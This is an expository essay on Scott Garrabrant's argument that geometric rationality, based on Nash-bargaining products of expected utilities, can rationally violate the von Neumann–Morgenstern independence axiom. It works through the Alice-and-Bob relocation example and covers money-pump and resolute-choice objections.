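# "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational": Scott Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom

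## The independence axiom and Garrabrant's definition of geometric rationality

"Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational" is an essay that Scott Garrabrant posted in late 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices under uncertainty obey a few simple axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Many economists and philosophers treat those axioms as a definition of rational choice. Garrabrant rejects one of them, the independence axiom, and proposes a looser standard that he calls geometric rationality. Every expected-utility maximizer meets this standard, and so do some agents who would rather flip a coin between two options than choose either one outright.

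Filan (2021) introduced Garrabrant in the podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. Garrabrant's earlier research also dealt with idealized reasoners. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen, 2016) is about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

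The essay is the seventh of eight posts in Garrabrant's (2022) series *Geometric Rationality*. Garrabrant expected it to be the last, but added an eighth on why LessWrong readers had drifted away from the habits of mind the series defends. When a reader praised the series for its solid theoretical grounding, Garrabrant disagreed. Garrabrant had planned to hold the posts back until that grounding existed, but published them early because readers wanted orientation after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The collapse was relevant to decision theory because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a well-known defender of expected-value reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen had once asked him about a gamble with a 51% chance of creating a second populated earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and Bankman-Fried had said he would take it.

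### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent ranks lotteries, and A ⪯ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A. Mixing lotteries A and C gives a third lottery, pC + (1−p)A, which yields C with probability p and A otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result rests on four axioms. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth is independence. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p short of 1,

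A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1−p)A ⪯ pC + (1−p)B.

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same chance of C into both A and B never changes which one the agent prefers. The usual argument for this is that the choice between A and B matters only if C doesn't happen, and in that case the agent is comparing A with B as before.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function U on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. Philosophers call this a representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists two main kinds of argument for expected utility theory: representation theorems and arguments about long-run averages.

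The proof relies mainly on independence. By continuity, any outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some gamble on those two. Suppose an outcome x is as good as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, and let U(x) = 0.6. Now take a lottery that yields x half the time and the best outcome the other half. By independence, replacing x with its equivalent gamble leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was. The result is a gamble on the best and worst alone, with a chance of the best equal to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. That number is the lottery's expected utility. Any lottery can be reduced to a single number this way, and the agent's preferences are called linear in the probabilities because the probabilities enter the sum only as multipliers, never squared or multiplied together.

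The argument can't continue without the swap. An agent who keeps the first three axioms can still have an orderly ranking, but the ranking need not come from an average. The LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* compares the fourth axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other postulates before they found that consistent geometries exist without it. The comparison is right that the fourth axiom doesn't follow from the other three, but it doesn't settle whether an agent ought to drop it.

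### Geometric averages and Nash bargaining

Garrabrant replaces the ordinary, or arithmetic, expectation with the geometric expectation, which is the product of the values, each raised to the power of its probability. If 4 and 9 each have probability one half, their arithmetic expectation is 6.5 and their geometric expectation is 4^½ × 9^½ = 2 × 3 = 6. The logarithm of the geometric expectation is the expected logarithm of the values, so maximizing one also maximizes the other. Low values pull a geometric expectation down sharply, and any zero with positive probability makes it zero.

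The product has a long history in bargaining theory. John Nash considered people who either reach an agreement or get a fallback outcome, and proposed that they choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the fallback. He proved that only this rule satisfies a short list of conditions, including that nobody could gain more without someone else losing, and that people in symmetric positions are treated alike.

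Another of Nash's conditions is that the units of utility don't matter, and this is the one that most attracts Garrabrant to the rule. Suppose agreement X gives two people gains of 6 and 3, while agreement Y gives them 4 and 4. X has the larger sum (9 against 8) and the larger product (18 against 16). If we measure the second person's gains in units a third the size, X gives 6 and 9, while Y gives 4 and 12. Y now has the larger sum (16 against 15), but X still has the larger product (54 against 48), because rescaling one person's utility multiplies every option's product by the same factor. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility, so a rule that doesn't depend on the unit is attractive.

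In the opening post of the series, Garrabrant uses a veil of ignorance, behind which you forget who you are and might be anyone affected by a decision. A utilitarian then maximizes the average of everyone's expected utility, while an egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever is worst off. Both choices depend on the units in which each person's utility is measured. The utilitarian gives everything to one person if that person's utilities are scaled up enough, and the egalitarian does the same for someone who can barely be pleased if that person's utilities are scaled down enough. On Garrabrant's reading, the Nash bargainer avoids both problems by taking the geometric expectation over who you might be.

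Garrabrant also argues that this is more than a compromise. Suppose that the probability of being each person and the location of each person's zero are fixed, that everyone can do better than zero at once, and that randomizing is allowed. Then some choice of units makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian both recommend the Nash solution. Rescaling each person's utility so that everyone gets exactly 1 at the Nash solution gives these units. Near 1, a small change in a number is nearly equal to the resulting change in its logarithm. So if some mixture raised the average utility, a small enough step towards it would also raise the average logarithm, but the Nash solution already maximizes that. The utilitarian therefore can't improve on the Nash solution. Neither can the egalitarian, because lifting anyone above 1 without pushing someone else below 1 would raise the average utility.

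### The definition

The post turns this rule for groups into a standard for a single agent. A preference ordering is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values in an interval such as 0 to 1, for which

L ⪯ M if and only if G_{U∼P} E_{O∼L} U(O) ≤ G_{U∼P} E_{O∼M} U(O).

Here L and M are lotteries, O is an outcome, E is the ordinary expectation and G is the geometric expectation. A lottery's score is the product of its expected utilities under each utility function, each raised to the power of that function's weight under P. The utility functions may belong to different people, as with the married couple in the post's main example, or to one person's competing concerns.

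The formula uses two kinds of average. The inner average is arithmetic because each utility function represents a party who maximizes expected utility, and the function already accounts for that party's attitude to risk. The outer average is geometric because it is taken across the parties, and fairness matters only between them.

Garrabrant's agent departs from expected utility maximization because it multiplies expectations, so a party's gain in one possible future can make up for the same party's loss in another. Changing either average would lose this effect. If both were geometric, and no outcome scored zero, the agent would maximize the expectation of a logarithm, which is still expected utility maximization. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) makes the more general point that a family of averages, applied to a single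 utility function, describes the same agents as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Reversing the order would also lose the effect, because an agent that multiplied utilities within each outcome and then averaged over outcomes would again maximize the expectation of one number per outcome.

Every von Neumann–Morgenstern agent is geometrically rational by this definition. Under mild assumptions, the agent's utility function can be rescaled to fit the interval. If P puts all its weight on the rescaled function, the geometric expectation is taken over a single number and equals that number, so the formula reduces to expected utility.

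The converse fails, as an example with two outcomes shows. Suppose there are two utility functions with equal weight. The first assigns 1 to outcome X and 0 to outcome Y, and the second reverses these values. X scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does Y. A fair coin flip between them gives each utility function an expected value of ½, for a score of √(½ × ½) = ½. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin flip to either outcome. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because the coin flip's expected utility is the average of the utilities of X and Y, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

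The agent is indifferent between X and Y, so independence requires it to stay indifferent when a 50% chance of X is mixed into each. But mixing X into X gives X, which scores 0, while mixing X into Y gives the coin, which scores ½. The same example violates betweenness, a much weaker condition under which a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. *On The Independence Axiom* lists betweenness among several ways in which decision theorists have relaxed independence since the 1980s, so Garrabrant's agents depart further from independence than some of the established alternatives do.

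The zeros simplify the arithmetic but aren't essential. With values of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 1 and 0, each outcome scores 0.3 and the coin still scores 0.5. The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If the first utility function has weight 0.7 and the second 0.3, the best lottery in the original example yields X 70% of the time, so each function's preferred outcome has a probability equal to its weight. Often the best choice involves no randomizing. If X gives the two functions values of 0.9 and 0.5 while Y gives them 0.4 and 0.6, X beats every mixture, because the second function's small gain from Y can't make up for the first function's large loss.

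### Kelly betting and the missing zero

Kelly betting, one of several techniques the series groups under the geometric heading, is consistent with the independence axiom, so finding it sensible is not a reason to give up the axiom. A Kelly bettor sizes bets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. Offered even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a Kelly bettor with $100 stakes $20 on heads. The expected result is $104 and the geometric expectation is about $102. Staking everything would raise the expected result to $120, but the 40% chance of ruin would reduce the geometric expectation to zero. The Kelly bettor turns down the higher expected wealth but still maximizes expected utility, because the logarithm of wealth is a single utility function. Garrabrant conceded this when a reader raised it, and added that the post's definition has more to do with Nash bargaining.

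A harder problem concerns where each utility function has its zero. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes neither the unit nor the zero of a utility function: add 1 to every value and the agent's choices stay the same. The product is indifferent to units but very sensitive to zeros. Let X give two parties 0.9 and 0.1, and let Y give them 0.5 and 0.4. Y has the larger product, 0.20 against 0.09. Now add 1 to the second party's values, which changes nothing about what that party wants. The products become 0.99 for X and 0.70 for Y, and the ranking flips. (Halving that party's values afterwards, to bring them back under 1, makes no difference to the ranking.)

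In Nash's bargaining setting, the zero is what each person gets if the talks break down. This is less clear with three or more parties, since two of them might strike a deal without the third. Two losses also multiply to a positive number, so a bargainer has to discard the options that leave people below their zero before comparing products. When the parties are a single person's wish for adventure and wish for security, it is hard to say what a breakdown of talks would be. Garrabrant suggested that the zero might stand for some default world, one good enough to be achievable for everybody at once, but the post's definition assumes utility functions whose zeros are already set. The final post of the series lists the origin of the zero points among the flaws that the earlier posts had not drawn attention to. This gap is serious because, until someone fills it, two people who agree on every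 fact and on what each party wants can still disagree about what geometric rationality recommends.

Garrabrant also found the definition inadequate and asked readers not to use it outside the post. Besides its problem with zeros, it lacks a foundation in axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their formula from conditions on preferences, whereas the post starts with a formula. Garrabrant looked for the missing conditions in *Concave Utility Question*, which put a mathematical problem to LessWrong readers. Every geometrically rational agent scores lotteries by a concave function, meaning that a mixture never scores below the weighted average of its parts' scores. So Garrabrant kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaced independence with two weaker rules: a mixture is never worse than the worse of its ingredients, and if mixing some of A into B brings no improvement,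 then A is no better than B. Garrabrant asked whether these conditions guarantee a concave score.

The two replacement rules don't guarantee that a ranking can be represented by a concave function. One counterexample is a ranking whose score climbs to a single peak and then falls, with a momentary flat spot on the way up. Any rescaling that smooths away the flat spot breaks concavity at the same height on the way down. The rules do imply the weaker property of quasi-concavity, at least with finitely many outcomes, but that is little more than a restatement of the first rule. Garrabrant still wanted axioms that would guarantee a concave function, and doubted that there would be any simple ones.

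## The married couple: how fairness breaks independence

The main example in Garrabrant's post, published on November 27, 2022, is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Garrabrant treats the couple as a single agent. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob's preference is so much stronger that they would move to Boston if these were the only options. Bob also has a chance at a job in California, where he would try to save the world. He would much prefer California to either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They put the chance of an offer at 80% and expect to hear within a week.

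They will take the offer if it comes, but they need a plan in case it doesn't. Since Bob does extremely well in most possible futures, they decide that Alice should have her way in the rest and settle on Atlanta. The couple therefore prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston". This breaks the independence axiom, under which adding the same 80% chance of California to both options can't change which one they prefer.

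### The choice in numbers

The post gives no utilities, so the figures below are illustrative. Alice and Bob have equal weight, so their geometric expectation is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. Ranking plans by the product gives the same order.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.275 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
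| California | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.205 | 0.535 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.550 |

The product of their utilities is higher for Boston when the couple chooses between the two cities alone, but higher for Atlanta when they choose a fallback. This happens because the product depends on proportional changes in each person's utility. With no job in prospect, moving from Boston to Atlanta slightly more than doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's to a fifth. With an 80% chance of California, the same move raises Alice's expected utility by a quarter and lowers Bob's by only 9%, because most of his expected utility comes from California.

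If p is the chance of the job offer, Atlanta's lead over Boston as a fallback is 0.225 × (1 − p) × (p − 11/45), so the preference switches from Boston to Atlanta once p passes 11/45, or about 24%. Ranking the cities by their average never produces a reversal. Boston leads by 0.075 on its own and still leads by 0.015 as a fallback that matters only a fifth of the time. Unequal weights don't produce a reversal either. Atlanta has the higher average in both cases if Alice has more than 8/13 of the weight, and Boston does if she has less.

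Garrabrant doesn't mention that these numbers also make the couple prefer some gambles to certainty. If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, they would do best with a weighted coin that sends them to Atlanta 22.5% of the time, which scores 0.105, compared with 0.100 for Boston. As California becomes more likely, they want a higher chance of Atlanta in the fallback. Once the chance of California reaches about 48%, they want Atlanta as the certain fallback, because the uncertainty about the job replaces the coin. More awkwardly, they slightly prefer an 80% chance of California, with Atlanta as the fallback, to a guaranteed move to California.

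The missing zero matters here too: adding 1 to all of Bob's values makes Atlanta the better city even with no job in prospect.

### Diamond's coin and Machina's mother

Economists had argued about cases like this for decades. In 1955 John Harsanyi started from axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and derived that society should rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum leaves no room for fair chances. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, illustrates the objection with a single kidney and two patients, each of whom gets a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The sum of expected utilities is 1 whether the kidney goes directly to either patient or is assigned by a coin toss. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. The product of expected utilities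 also ranks the toss higher, since it is a quarter for the toss and zero for either direct gift.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain this preference by giving chances a value of their own. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth more than half as much as a certain kidney, then two 50% chances are worth more than one certainty. They argue that this attitude is rationally permissible but not required. Garrabrant's standard is similarly permissive, because a couple that maximized a weighted sum would also count as geometrically rational.

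A well-known version of the case comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one outright. Suppose the daughter wins the toss. The son can point out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and ask her to toss again. The mother refuses because he has already had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson support her by calculating that a second toss after a loss would give the loser a three-quarters chance overall and leave the winner of the first toss with one quarter.

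Bob in Atlanta is in a similar position to the son. He has lost, and the couple counts the chance he had as part of what he received. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, describe the same attitude in a bargaining game where someone accepts getting nothing because an equally likely draw would have given them everything.

The closest forerunner of Garrabrant's example appears in Fudenberg and Levine's *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (2010). They consider someone who would rather take $8 and leave you $5 than have you both get $7. If a coin toss decides whether this person faces that choice or gets $1,000 while you get nothing, they may prefer $7 each, because the toss already favors them so much. The $1,000 outcome corresponds to California in Garrabrant's example. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this pattern of preferences violates independence,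 even if the axiom applies only to fair coins.

However, a wish for fairness doesn't by itself break the axiom. Suppose another couple cares about how evenly things actually turn out, so it multiplies the spouses' utilities within each possible future and then averages the results. It scores the Atlanta plan 0.169 and the Boston plan 0.18, so it chooses Boston with or without California and obeys independence. Only fairness in chances causes the reversal. Its drawback is that Garrabrant's couple accepts a one-in-five risk of leaving Bob with 0.10, the lowest utility in the table.

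Geometric rationality also cannot capture another kind of fairness, the wish that people prosper or suffer together. A coin flip that gives both spouses 1 on heads and both 0 on tails has the same score as a flip that decides which spouse gets 1 and which gets 0, because each spouse's expected utility is ½ either way. Fudenberg and Levine show that any ranking based only on each person's expected utility has this limitation.

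### Describing the outcomes more finely

One reader of the post argued that Alice and Bob don't break the axiom if they describe their outcomes properly. Atlanta after a failed job application could be a different outcome from Atlanta with no job ever in prospect, and the couple could value the two differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors allow this, letting an outcome include any fact about the decision-maker's situation that he or she cares about.

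The reader proposed adding to each outcome whether the offer came, but the outcome also has to include how likely the offer was. With the numbers above, the couple would settle in Boston if they had missed a 10% chance of California, and in Atlanta if they had missed an 80% chance. No offer came in either case, so a utility function that depends only on the city and whether the offer came must rank the same city higher both times.

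Including the probability in the description of each outcome restores independence, but it also makes the axiom impossible to violate. Independence compares a choice between two cities with a choice between two mixtures that contain the same cities. If Atlanta becomes a different outcome whenever the surrounding probabilities change, no outcome ever appears in both choices, so there is nothing to compare. Alice and Bob then satisfy the axiom while doing exactly what they did before, and a critic can't use it to object to their behavior.

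A defender of the axiom could allow two descriptions of Atlanta only if the difference between them is worth caring about. Whether the couple breaks the axiom then depends on whether it is reasonable to care about a lost chance, which was the original disagreement. Bradley and Stefánsson's case for valuing fair chances works whether one gives up the axiom or redescribes the outcomes, so they don't choose between the two.

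Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, asks whether a lost chance matters and suspects that much of the coin's appeal has other sources. People may enjoy being treated even-handedly, and a public toss would give them that enjoyment while a secret one wouldn't. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. A von Neumann–Morgenstern agent can approve of coins for all of these reasons. Peitler therefore suggests imagining a secret toss with an unbiased arbitrator and asking whether it still seems better than a direct gift.

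The points about ties and bias do little to weaken Garrabrant's example, because the couple strictly prefers Boston to Atlanta, so there is no tie to break, and there is no arbitrator to restrain. Secrecy is more of a problem. Suppose a friend is choosing a city for the couple and knows that Bob had an 80% chance at the California job, which has just fallen through. Alice and Bob never knew he had that chance. Under the couple's own rule, the friend should send them to Atlanta, making Bob much worse off for the sake of a chance he didn't know about. This is harder to accept than the original story, which suggests that some of that story's appeal comes from an agreement that both spouses know about and feel bound by.

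### Harsanyi's theorem and the preferences of groups

Another reader saw the example as a special case of a problem Harsanyi had already solved. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a group and each of its members obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences. It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities.

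In outline, the proof starts from the assumption that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's score therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes those expected utilities in the same proportions and, because the group obeys independence, mixes the group's scores in those proportions too. The group's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, possibly plus a constant.

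In the comments on the post, Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. The reader answered that this depends on what counts as a preference, but that rules for group choice don't generally behave like preferences, so Alice and Bob have a decision procedure instead. The reader added that, by Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum deserves to be called a group's preferences. A group can have good practical reasons to use another procedure, but on this view nobody should present it as a rival account of rationality.

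The theorem can't settle Garrabrant's question, however, because it assumes that the group obeys independence, which Diamond and Garrabrant reject. Anyone who already accepts the axiom for groups learns from Harsanyi that the group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But others can read the theorem as a reason to drop the axiom, since a weighted sum never ranks a fair toss for the kidney above both of its possible outcomes.

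Harsanyi did offer a reason to keep the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts his 1975 reply to critics, in which he argued that people acting on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs. Amartya Sen responded that a higher standard needn't include the independence axiom. Sen seems right. Harsanyi's argument gives a couple reason to choose carefully, but choosing carefully requires following the axiom only if something else already supports it.

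Peitler poses a better challenge to Garrabrant by showing that a sum, like Nash's product, can be unaffected by the units in which each person's utility is measured. Peitler's alternative, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utility so that a breakdown of talks counts as 0 and their best available option counts as 1, then adds the results. Within any one set of options, this rule never ranks a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes.

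With a breakdown at zero, this rule gives the same decisions that Alice and Bob make. Between Atlanta and Boston alone, Atlanta gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and Boston gets about 0.44 + 1 = 1.44. Between the two plans that include California, the Atlanta plan gets about 1 + 0.91 = 1.91 and the Boston plan gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The preference reverses because Bob's best available option has improved, so each unit of his utility now counts for less. The rule still breaks independence across the two situations, since no fixed set of weights gives both answers. But a couple using it can share out satisfaction as Alice and Bob do without ever preferring a coin toss to both of its results, a preference that is the oddest feature of geometric rationality.

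### Compensating Alice

The example also assumes that the spouses can bargain only over where they live. A reader pointed out that Bob could offer Alice a kind of insurance, where they move to Boston if the California job falls through and he compensates her. Suppose utility transfers between them one for one, and Bob promises to give Alice 0.3 in that event. Alice's expected utility becomes 0.26 and Bob's becomes 0.84, compared with 0.25 and 0.82 under the Atlanta plan. Both are better off, so choosing Atlanta would be a mistake.

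Garrabrant agrees that if Alice and Bob can transfer as much utility as they like at a fixed rate, they should choose the city with the larger total and compensate each other afterwards. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a later post defending geometric methods, gives the example of 100 tokens that one person can exchange for a penny each and another for $10 million each. Nash's rule gives them 50 tokens each if they can't pay each other. If they can, the second person takes all the tokens and they split the billion dollars. Whenever both can pay for any change they want, Nash bargaining means maximizing the total and dividing it equally. A couple in that position would choose Boston with or without California, and their choice of city would satisfy independence.

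Garrabrant's defence is that the example rules out such deals. The post uses a decision about where to live for good because it is so large that compensation may not be possible. That assumption is reasonable, but it has to be quite strong. In the numbers above, Bob loses 0.4 if they go to Atlanta instead of Boston, while Alice gains only 0.25, so a deal can leave them both better off in Boston even if more than a third of what Bob gives up is lost in the exchange. Married people also have many things to trade over a lifetime, including holidays, housework and whose career comes first next time. The example's case for breaking independence is therefore strongest when the thing at stake is indivisible and nothing else can make up for it, as with Diamond's kidney.

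### From two people to one

Garrabrant chose a couple because it makes the desire for fairness easy to see, but the post's larger claim is that one person can reasonably treat their own competing desires this way. "Respecting your Local Preferences", which Garrabrant had posted the day before, gives an example. A person has a desire to save the world, with two thirds of the weight, and a desire to play video games, with one third. In five possible situations, working to save the world would achieve one, two, three, four or five units of good. The weighted product is largest if the person works in the three situations where work achieves the most and plays games in the other two. This is true even if the world is billions of times more important than the games, because changing the units in which either desire is measured doesn't change which plan has the largest product.

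Garrabrant then objected to this calculation because some desires are local, meaning that they concern only the situation the person is actually in. A wish to play video games may be like that. If you spend today working, the games you would have played under other circumstances don't make up for it. So Garrabrant doesn't think that gains in other possible worlds should compensate for every unmet desire, and we can't tell from the story of Alice and Bob which desires they should compensate for.

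The couple also has features that a single mind lacks. If Bob always gets his way, Alice can complain and refuse to go along. A person who ignores their wish for adventure for a year may regret it, but they haven't wronged the wish. The utilities of a person's separate desires are also harder to measure. You could in principle find Bob's utilities by asking which gambles he would accept, but you can't offer gambles to just one of his desires.

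Garrabrant asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. This question also creates a difficulty for Garrabrant's own model, which gives Bob a single utility function and assumes that he maximizes its expected value. If Bob is himself a bargain among desires, he has no such function. The formula still works in that case, because a product of products is still a product, so each of Bob's desires can enter it directly with a share of his weight. But each desire must then rank lotteries by expected utility, which requires independence to hold for desires. The example gives no reason why it should hold for a desire if it can fail for a person.

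## Can an agent that breaks independence be exploited?

The usual argument for the independence axiom is that breaking it leaves you open to a money pump, a series of offers that you accept one by one, ending up worse off than you could have been. Garrabrant calls this a Dutch book and considers how someone might try it on Alice and Bob.

The couple first chooses a policy, a plan that fixes in advance what to do after each possible observation. As before, they prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback from California, so they choose the Atlanta policy, which scores 0.205, over the Boston policy, which scores 0.18. A week later they learn that there is no job offer, and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, Boston scores 0.10 and Atlanta 0.045, so they pay. They end up carrying out the policy they had scored lower, and they have paid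 for a fallback that was free at the start.

They would pay much more than a penny. Even after a fee that lowers each person's utility by 0.09, Boston scores 0.11 × 0.41 = 0.0451, just above Atlanta. Judged from the start, a policy of paying that fee to go to Boston scores about 0.16, worse than both policies they first considered.

This couple didn't see the second offer coming, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that works even on people who know every offer in advance. In Alice and Bob's case, the couple starts with the Atlanta policy. Before the news about the job arrives, a trader offers to lock that policy in for a fee. If they refuse and the job falls through, the trader will let them swap Atlanta for Boston at no charge. They know they would take the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing the Boston policy, with its score of 0.18. Suppose the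 fee takes 0.02 from each of them. Paying it gives Alice 0.23 and Bob 0.80, for a score of 0.184, so they pay. But they could have kept the Atlanta policy for free by refusing both offers.

### Why the couple keeps its penny

Garrabrant replies that Alice and Bob don't want to switch to Boston. They know there is no job offer, but they still count the possible worlds in which Bob is in California. He does so well in those worlds that he can accept a loss in this one. The couple therefore compares whole policies again, gets 0.205 and 0.18 as before, and turns down the penny deal. The same reply works against Gustafsson's pump, since a couple that will refuse the swap has no reason to pay for protection against it.

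Garrabrant calls this behavior updateless. An updateless agent learns from evidence and can act differently depending on what it observes. But it evaluates its policy as a whole, still counting the possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

One reader of the post didn't understand how the couple could refuse to swap Atlanta for Boston while still preferring Boston. Garrabrant answered that Atlanta alone isn't fair to Bob, but an 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback is. The couple therefore prefers Boston only when California was never possible. Another reader objected that Bob would be happier in Boston whatever he had agreed to, and that his promise only means that going there would upset Alice. Garrabrant replied that the preferences at issue are the couple's. This is consistent, but it protects the couple only as long as they act as one agent, and Bob might well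 accept the trader's offer if he could do so alone.

Garrabrant also considers a harder case, in which the couple never made a plan. Bob gets the offer and they decide on California, but the job loses its funding overnight. They then compare Atlanta and Boston for the first time. Garrabrant suggests that they might work out what they would have chosen if they had considered this possibility in advance, and so go to Atlanta.

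The answer depends on when they imagine making the plan. On the day the offer arrived, California was almost certain, so they would have chosen Atlanta as the fallback. If they instead imagine planning before Bob had heard of the job, the chance of California was only 4%. With the utilities used earlier, the best plan then puts them in Atlanta in a quarter of all possible futures. The score is the same whether those are futures where a job falls through or futures picked by rolling dice, so the early plan doesn't settle where to go now. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* similarly complained that sticking to plans in general gives special importance to the moment when the agent fixes its strategy.

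### Hammond's result

A result that Peter Hammond published in 1988 underlies this dispute. *On The Independence Axiom* explains it as showing that two principles about choices over time together imply the independence axiom. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that you carry out the plan you made. The second is consequentialism, which here means that each choice depends only on what is still possible when you make it, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Bradley and Stefánsson add reduction, an often unstated assumption that you rank plans the same way you rank the lotteries they amount to.

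Alice and Bob's example shows why these principles conflict with breaking the axiom. They rank the lottery "California, otherwise Atlanta" above "California, otherwise Boston", so by reduction they adopt the Atlanta plan. If the job falls through, dynamic consistency requires them to go to Atlanta, but consequentialism requires them to choose as if the two cities had always been the only options, which means Boston. They can satisfy all three principles only if they rank the cities the same way with and without California, as independence requires.

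Garrabrant keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed a similar position, called resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would now choose differently based only on the options that remain. If Alice and Bob made a plan, they go to Atlanta under both resolute choice and updatelessness. In the harder case they have no plan to carry out, so only updatelessness applies.

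Sophisticated choice instead keeps consequentialism and has the agent predict what it will choose later and plan around that. A sophisticated Alice and Bob would foresee that they'd abandon Atlanta and choose the Boston policy from the start. They would never break a plan, but they would settle for a score of 0.18 when 0.205 was available. They would also pay the trader's fee and end up with a plan that is worse in every possible future than one they could have had for free.

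*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley pointed out that philosophers usually count paying for something you could have kept for free as being money-pumped, and the essay's author added a correction. Thornley also objected to the essay's use of rank-dependent utility and prospect theory as evidence that independence is too strong, since both began as descriptions of how people choose rather than how they should choose. His third objection, that the essay hadn't dealt with the arguments against resolute choice, was more serious for Garrabrant.

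### Is it rational to stick to the plan?

The best of those arguments come from Gustafsson, who examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one version, you follow your plan even though you would now prefer not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational because your present preferences already cover everything you care about, so nothing is left to outweigh them. In another version, adopting a plan changes your preferences so that you want to follow it. This stops the money pump, but you have given up the preferences you were meant to defend. Thornley posed these two options as a dilemma for *On The Independence Axiom*.

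The author replied that an agent's preferences can be about the whole course of events from the beginning. Such an agent wants the same thing at every step, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. Garrabrant can give the same answer for Alice and Bob, who have always preferred Atlanta if they miss an 80% chance of California.

This describes an agent that avoids both halves of the dilemma, but it doesn't give a reason to be one. Gustafsson's pump again assumes consequentialism, the view that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options you can still reach. The reply depends on rejecting this. Someone who accepts it will ask why the couple, with the job gone, should care about worlds where Bob got it, and answering that they always cared about those worlds just restates the position.

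Gustafsson asks this question about a version of resolute choice close to Garrabrant's view. In this version, you care whether you stick to your plan, so outcomes include how you arrived at them. Gustafsson objects that having made a plan is no reason to follow it now, and that caring about money you could have saved earlier is a sunk-cost mistake.

But Gustafsson agrees that, in Machina's example of the mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, it seems rational for her to respect the result. Gustafsson's explanation is that a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. By the same reasoning, Alice and Bob can rationally refuse to pay for Boston. Gustafsson's remaining disagreement with Garrabrant is over whether Alice and Bob have broken the independence axiom or only described their outcomes too coarsely.

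Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion about money pumps in general in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* A pump requires the same outcome to appear at several points in a sequence of choices. If outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares about how it reached an outcome, such a sequence may be impossible. Schwarz adds that expected utility theory provides a rule for ranking lotteries only if the agent doesn't care about "non-local things like fairness or integrity or predictability".

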